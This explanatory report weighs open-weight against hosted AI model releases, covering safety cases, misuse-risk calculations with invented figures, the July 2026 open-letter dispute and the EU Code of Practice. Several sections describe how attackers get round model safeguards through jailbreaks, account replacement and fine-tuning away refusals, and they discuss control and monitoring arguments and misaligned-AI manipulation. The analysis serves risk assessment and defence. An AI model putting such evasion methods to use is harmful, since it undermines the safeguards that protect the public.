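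In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that advanced models can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that the remaining difficulty is installing the fixes. Suppose defenders find a flaw within a month of a closed model's release, the software's maintainers take the customary three months to publish a repair, and a hospital installs updates every three months. The hospital might be exposed for up to seven months after the release, while an equally capable open model could be available after four.

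A patch that people don't install can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Anthropic's red team, which studies how people might misuse its models, noted in June 2026 that a large share of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Setting up automatic updates and taking old equipment off the network are therefore probably better uses of time than finding more flaws.

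Governments have drawn similar conclusions. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve AI's offensive abilities for well-meaning users. Even if that is true, the restrictions on Mythos Preview were useful, because defenders used the months of restricted access to find flaws before attackers had a similar model.

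Medical defences take far longer. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. A six-month lag would allow time for only a small part of that work.

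Relying on the lag may therefore be reasonable for software that updates itself but not for biological weapons. In biology, defenders have to begin years before the model exists, with measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening DNA orders. The case for filtering the training data is also stronger in biology, because a premature release leaves defenders no time to catch up.

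### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI signed later and that Anthropic was conspicuously absent.

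The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they reason that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also point out that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

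Hugging Face staff needed GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in there because American models would not help. *When guardrails go wrong* uses the episode as an example of how open models make cyber defence easier. Saxe also thinks AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it lets them fix flaws in bulk.

Three days after the letter, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning legitimate American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models exempt.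 The testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

Both sides oppose a general ban and accept that nobody can recall published weights. They differ mainly over what should justify a restriction. The letter's signatories would wait for demonstrated harm, while Amodei would act on test results.

Waiting for demonstrated harm works better for hosted models, because a provider that sees harm can still withdraw the model. Once weights are open, the release can't be reversed, even if evidence of harm emerges later. That evidence may never emerge, since nobody can watch private copies and attackers rarely say which model they used. Donweb's article reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out.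 According to the article, he considers this a reason not to ban open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but six weeks is a short time and attacks are hard to attribute.

Tests before release can measure what a model is able to do, but not whether attackers or defenders will make more use of it. Finding that out would require tracking how quickly defenders repair flaws, how often attackers exploit them first, and how both change after a capable open model appears. Until such figures exist, Amodei's approach is safer for biology, where one mistake could kill millions of people and defences take years to develop. The signatories have a stronger case in cybersecurity, if defenders get the capable models first and use the time to install repairs.

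## Writing a safety case for a hosted model and for an offline one

Before releasing a model, a provider has to combine its test results, its safeguards and any comparison with rival models into one argument that a sceptical reader can check. This argument, called a safety case, sets out why the system is safe enough in a stated setting and gives evidence for each step. Six British industries already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI.

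### What a safety case contains

Clymer and colleagues build a case in six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including its filters and the people who review alarms, and where it will run.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as a terrorist using the model to make a weapon.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting.
4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as an agent together with its monitor.
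5. Show that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The case is an argument that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period, the deployment window, is below some limit, for example 0.1%. If the provider wants to run the system for longer, somebody has to assess it again.

Safety cases for hosted and offline models diverge at the third step. One of Clymer and colleagues' example assumptions is that the weights are secure from human actors. A hosting provider can try to make that true, but publishing the weights makes it false immediately.

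### Which arguments survive offline

Clymer and colleagues sort the main safety arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

In an inability argument, the provider claims that the model could not cause the harm even without restrictions. Testers design harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, and show that it still fails. Because the argument doesn't rely on restrictions, most of it still applies after the weights are published. However, the model has to remain incapable for the whole deployment window. A hosting provider can keep testing the model, follow improvements in the software that people build around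 models, and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Once the weights are public, the provider can no longer withdraw the model, so the provider has to forecast such improvements and leave a margin of safety.

Control and trustworthiness arguments both require secure weights. A control argument relies on measures such as monitoring, and a trustworthiness argument relies on how the model behaves. Neither works offline against a malicious operator, who can remove those measures or retrain the model.

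An honest operator can still use both kinds of argument. If a hospital keeps its copy secure and runs a monitor, it can write a control argument about its own agents. It can also use the provider's evidence of good behaviour as long as nobody changes the weights. The provider can help by publishing that evidence with the weights.

Deference means relying on an AI adviser's judgment that another model is safe. The adviser could make this judgment before release, so the argument doesn't require control over the running model, but the adviser would have to consider modified copies too. The developer would also have to argue that the adviser is trustworthy, and in 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought that AI systems were far from credible enough.

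The argument that a model lacks dangerous abilities holds up best after its weights are published, but it is also the first to fail as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of these abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise predicts that both inability and control arguments will eventually fail, leaving developers to rely on trustworthiness. A hosting provider can move from one argument to the next as its models improve, but a provider of open weights can't do this for misuse by malicious users. It has to keep the model incapable in the most dangerous subjects, for example by filtering the training data, or show that society could withstand the misuse.

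### Where bans and repairs enter the reasoning

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a case for an imaginary provider whose hosted model could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The case has three main claims:

- The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
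- While the safeguards work and the provider follows its policies, the risk along that route stays below a limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

The evidence for the second claim is a measurement of how long the safeguards delay an attacker. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered and record how long it takes. Constant bans would interrupt the test, so the provider leaves their accounts open, notes each time it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Repairs also slow the attacker. The provider retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so an attacker may have to keep finding new ones.

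The provider then converts time into risk. The harm to expect in a year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The model's contribution is R with the model minus R without it. The safeguards enter through p:

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

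Here r is the number of requests the attacker gets answered, Q is the number he would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time he needs to get around the safeguards. His chance of success is p_open with an unprotected model and p_safe with the protected one.

Suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and would ask for five a day, which takes 60 days. Searching for jailbreaks takes another 90 days, and replacing ten lost accounts at three days each adds 30. After 180 days he has the same chance of success that an unprotected model would have given him after 60. The safeguards reduce risk because many people would give up before then.

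Offline, E(r) shrinks to the time it takes to find and install a copy without refusals, and it doesn't grow with the number of requests. The protected model's curve is then almost the same as the unprotected model's, however well the hosted safeguards performed in testing.

The provider in the example also promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers needed time to use the new help. A one-month response was therefore fast enough, though they acknowledge it would be too slow for harms that take only days. If the weights were published, nobody could make the correction during those three months.

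The third claim fails too. Its evidence is that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, but with a popular open-weight model, some people clearly are. The example covers only safeguards on hosted models, so this is not a flaw in it.

The rest of the calculation still works offline. Screening DNA orders lowers an attacker's chance of success, and a faster emergency response lowers the damage, whichever copy of the model the attacker uses. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues note that their formula can include such measures.

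### Converting a hosted case

A planner who has a case for a hosted model can adapt it for an offline release as follows:

1. Apply the four-step test to each claim, noting which powers it needs and who will hold them after release.
2. Delete every claim that needs a power nobody will hold, or that only the attacker will hold. If an honest operator will hold it, move the claim to a separate case for that operator.
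3. Add claims about modified copies. These should cover copies without refusals, copies that someone has retrained for a dangerous subject, and copies connected to search engines and other tools.
4. Extend the deployment window to the life of the weights, and state what tools and computing an attacker will have near its end.
5. Check whether the top claim still follows from what is left. If it doesn't, reduce the model's dangerous abilities or don't publish it.

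Applied to the 2025 example, the conversion looks like this:

| Claim in the hosted case | Powers it needs | Result offline | What the provider must show instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds risk only by helping novices along one route | None | Needs new tests, because experts can retrain the model | Retraining opens no other route to serious harm |
| The test requests are typical of what an attacker would ask | None | Holds | The same, with the tools an attacker could add |
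| Getting round the safeguards takes a novice too long | Block answers, know the user | Fails | A novice with a stripped copy still lacks essential help |
| The provider corrects rising risk within a month | See requests, change or withdraw the model | Fails | The risk stays below the limit without any correction |
| The safeguards stay in place | Control of the weights | Fails | The case holds without them |

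The fourth step matters because tampering gets easier after release and better software can make an old model more capable. Published weights can be used indefinitely, so the provider has to choose how long the safety case should cover and defend that choice. A reasonable period is the time until freely available models are clearly more capable than this one in every dangerous subject, since few attackers would prefer it after that.

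### A worked example with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a catastrophe. Without AI each has a 0.1% chance of success, and full help from the model raises that to 1%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. If all of them get full help, the number of extra catastrophes to expect each year is

100 × 0.009 = 0.9

Now suppose the provider hosts the model and its safeguards let 5% of these people through. The figure falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If the provider publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and the figure returns to 0.9. To make the published model as safe as the hosted one, the provider would have to cut the model's help to a twentieth, so that it adds only 0.045 points to each attacker's chance. Data-filtering experiments can't yet show whether a filter achieves this.

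The hosted figure assumes that nobody steals the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that thieves take them and spread them, and that this happens at the start of the year. The expected figure becomes

0.95 × 0.045 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.088

so a fairly small chance of theft roughly doubles the risk from the hosted model.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Hosted, no theft | Hosted, with the chance of theft | Published |
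|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 0.088 | 0.9 |
| 10 attempts a year instead of 100 | 0.0045 | 0.0088 | 0.09 |
| Safeguards let 1% through | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.9 |
| Safeguards let 20% through | 0.18 | 0.216 | 0.9 |
| 1% chance of theft | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.9 |
| 20% chance of theft | 0.045 | 0.216 | 0.9 |
| A universal jailbreak lets everyone through for one month | 0.116 | 0.155 | 0.9 |
| Filtering the training data halves the model's help | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.45 |
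| Twice as many people try once the weights are public | 0.045 | 0.133 | 1.8 |

Nobody knows how many people attempt catastrophes, but changing that number would change all three results by the same factor. The comparison between hosting and publishing is therefore much more reliable than any of the totals. None of the totals is reassuring, since even 0.045 a year means one extra catastrophe every 22 years.

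Better filters don't reduce the published model's risk, while halving the help the model gives halves the risk in every column. In the jailbreak row, one month without protection more than doubles the hosted model's risk, and a repair within one week would have kept it to about 0.061.

The example leaves out other models. If people can already download an equally capable one, publishing this one adds little risk, and so does its theft. The example also treats all attackers alike, although the most capable ones are probably better at getting past safeguards and more likely to succeed afterwards. A real safety case should assess attackers of different ability separately.

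### Why a hosted case needs a security claim

With a chance s that an attacker gets through the safeguards and a chance t that the weights have leaked, the risk in the example is

0.9 × [1 − (1 − s)(1 − t)]

The two chances are interchangeable in this formula, so cutting either from 5% to 1% while the other stays at 5% lowers the total from 0.088 to 0.054. A provider that has already reduced s to 1% gains little from a better filter while t remains at 5%, and would do more good by spending the money on protecting the weights.

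The provider also can't repair a theft the way it can repair a jailbreak. If the yearly chance stays at 5%, the chance that the weights have leaked reaches about 23% by the fifth year, and the expected figure for that year is about 0.24, more than five times the figure without theft. The actual risk depends on the thief. A foreign intelligence service might keep the weights to itself, in which case most of the 100 attackers would never get them, but a criminal group might sell them to anyone.

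A safety case for a hosted model needs to name the people likely to steal the weights, including employees, and give evidence that they would fail. It also needs to cover the period after the service closes, because the weights can be stolen until the provider deletes the last copy or publishes the model.

### Updating a case after publication

Clymer and colleagues (2024) recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke the certificate if it doesn't. This can end the danger from a hosted model, but copies of published weights will keep working after the certificate is revoked.

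Suppose, again with invented figures, that one safety case in ten overlooks a fault that allows 0.9 extra catastrophes a year. If a hosting provider finds the fault and withdraws the model after three months, the error adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.0225 expected catastrophes. If the weights are public and remain useful to attackers for ten years, it adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9. That is 40 times as many, although both safety cases were equally likely to be wrong. Ten years may be too long, because attackers will move to better models, but even two years would give eight times as many as the hosted model.

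New evidence about a published model is still useful for warning people and strengthening defences. The UK AI Security Institute also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner, at least among honest users.

The provider therefore has to allow for its own mistakes before it publishes, for example by requiring a wider margin between the tested model and the danger level.

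### Thresholds and zones for open release

A safety case needs a limit to compare the risk with. The framework by Tse and colleagues sets that limit by weighing four things:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people run the model;
- the threat source, which includes malicious users, human error and faults in the model itself;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model makes possible without added safeguards;
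- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment less controlled and allows every kind of threat at once, so an open-weight model can cross the threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. For a hosted model, Tse and colleagues accept ability as measured with the provider's refusals and monitoring in place, but for an open-weight model they count whatever a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights.

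They then sort releases into three zones:

| Zone | Meaning | Decision on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously retrained copies | Publish, with documentation and some follow-up of the model's effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by hosting platforms | Restrict or stage access, for example to vetted researchers, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
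| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber attacks | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The framework's best feature is that its green zone covers modified copies, which rules out a safety case based on refusals alone. Its treatment of the yellow zone is less clear. Tse and colleagues include staged release among the ways to handle yellow-zone risk, but the final stage may be publication, after which the restrictions no longer apply. Before publishing the weights, a provider should therefore have new evidence that justifies moving the model to green, since completing the planned stages is not enough.

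The thresholds also contain no numbers. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement across the four dimensions, so two honest teams could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to judge because it varies by country. Published weights reach every country, including those without DNA screening or a good emergency service, so a developer should not set its threshold by the best-prepared countries.

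If a model turns out to be red after publication, Tse and colleagues can suggest only measures for the wider community to take, such as platform controls and stronger defences.

### What the EU code asks of open models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source providers may be exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties but not from these extra ones.

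Providers can meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means. The code's safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires something close to a safety case. Before placing a model on the market, a provider must give a detailed justification, including safety margins, for why the risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For an open-weight model, one obvious condition is that somebody publishes a capable copy that no longer refuses harmful requests.

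Several other measures affect open models directly. Safeguards must withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, well enough for the way the provider plans to release the model. A provider that relies on refusals would struggle to meet this requirement if it published the weights. Providers must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. They must normally give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

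Monitoring after release is compulsory for open models too, but the code allows methods that don't require seeing users' requests. A provider can watch software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of use, or set up channels for reporting incidents. These methods would probably reveal popular modified copies and careless accidents, but rarely a careful attacker.

Other parts of the code fit open weights badly. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the provider must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", but nobody can recall published weights. Providers also have to update their risk report when circumstances change, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. A provider may learn something from these updates that helps with its next release, but they can't make weights it has already published safer.

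The code requires protection against theft until the provider publishes or securely deletes the weights. It exempts models that are less capable than one the public can already download. The exemption makes sense when the stolen model would give a thief nothing new. But a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger in a particular subject, such as virology, so a provider should compare its model with the public one subject by subject before using the exemption.

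According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), someone who modifies a model usually takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If that figure is unknown and the original carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

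Removing safeguards takes far less computing than that threshold. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training, and a third is about 600 times that. Regulators can still judge a change significant on other grounds, but the computing threshold is better for identifying companies that build substantially new models than people who remove safeguards from existing ones. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records would also fall below the threshold, which seems right.

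The code binds only the companies that sign it. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which have published capable open-weight models, are not on the list. They must still comply with the Act when they place such models on the European market.

The United States has a voluntary review of advanced models that apparently excludes those with open weights. MacCarthy (2026) argues against this exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Defenders of the exclusion say a review would be pointless because criminals will use a modified copy, not the one reviewers tested. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. A review could also answer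 the objection directly by testing modified copies, as a good safety case already does.

### Faults a reviewer should look for

Safety cases have failed before. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper recalls the inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod MR2, whose author proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that assessors would concentrate on what could go wrong. The paper recommends having both, with independent experts writing a risk case against the provider's safety case. Reviewers of AI models can start with these faults:

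- The provider tested only the unmodified model.
- The provider promises to monitor, update or recall the model but has no means of doing so. For every such promise, ask whose computers the model will be running on.
- A figure in an offline case, such as a filter's block rate, comes from the hosted service.
- The case assumes that every attacker has to remove the safeguards himself.
- The case counts two safeguards as independent when the same attack defeats both. A single round of fine-tuning may remove refusals and restore unlearned knowledge, for example.
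- The deployment window ends when the provider's support ends, but people can go on using the weights.
- A hosted case doesn't mention theft, or covers it only while the service is running.
- The provider compares its model with an unfiltered rival that the public can't use, or with a baseline that rises after each release.
- The case depends on operators running a filter or monitor, with no evidence that they will.
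- The case covers misuse but leaves out harm that the model might cause without being asked.
- The provider chose the release date before the tests and never said which result would have stopped it.

If a reviewer finds one of these faults in the safety case for a hosted model, the provider may be able to start with a small group of users while it gathers the missing evidence. With an open-weight model, the provider has to correct the fault before it publishes the weights.
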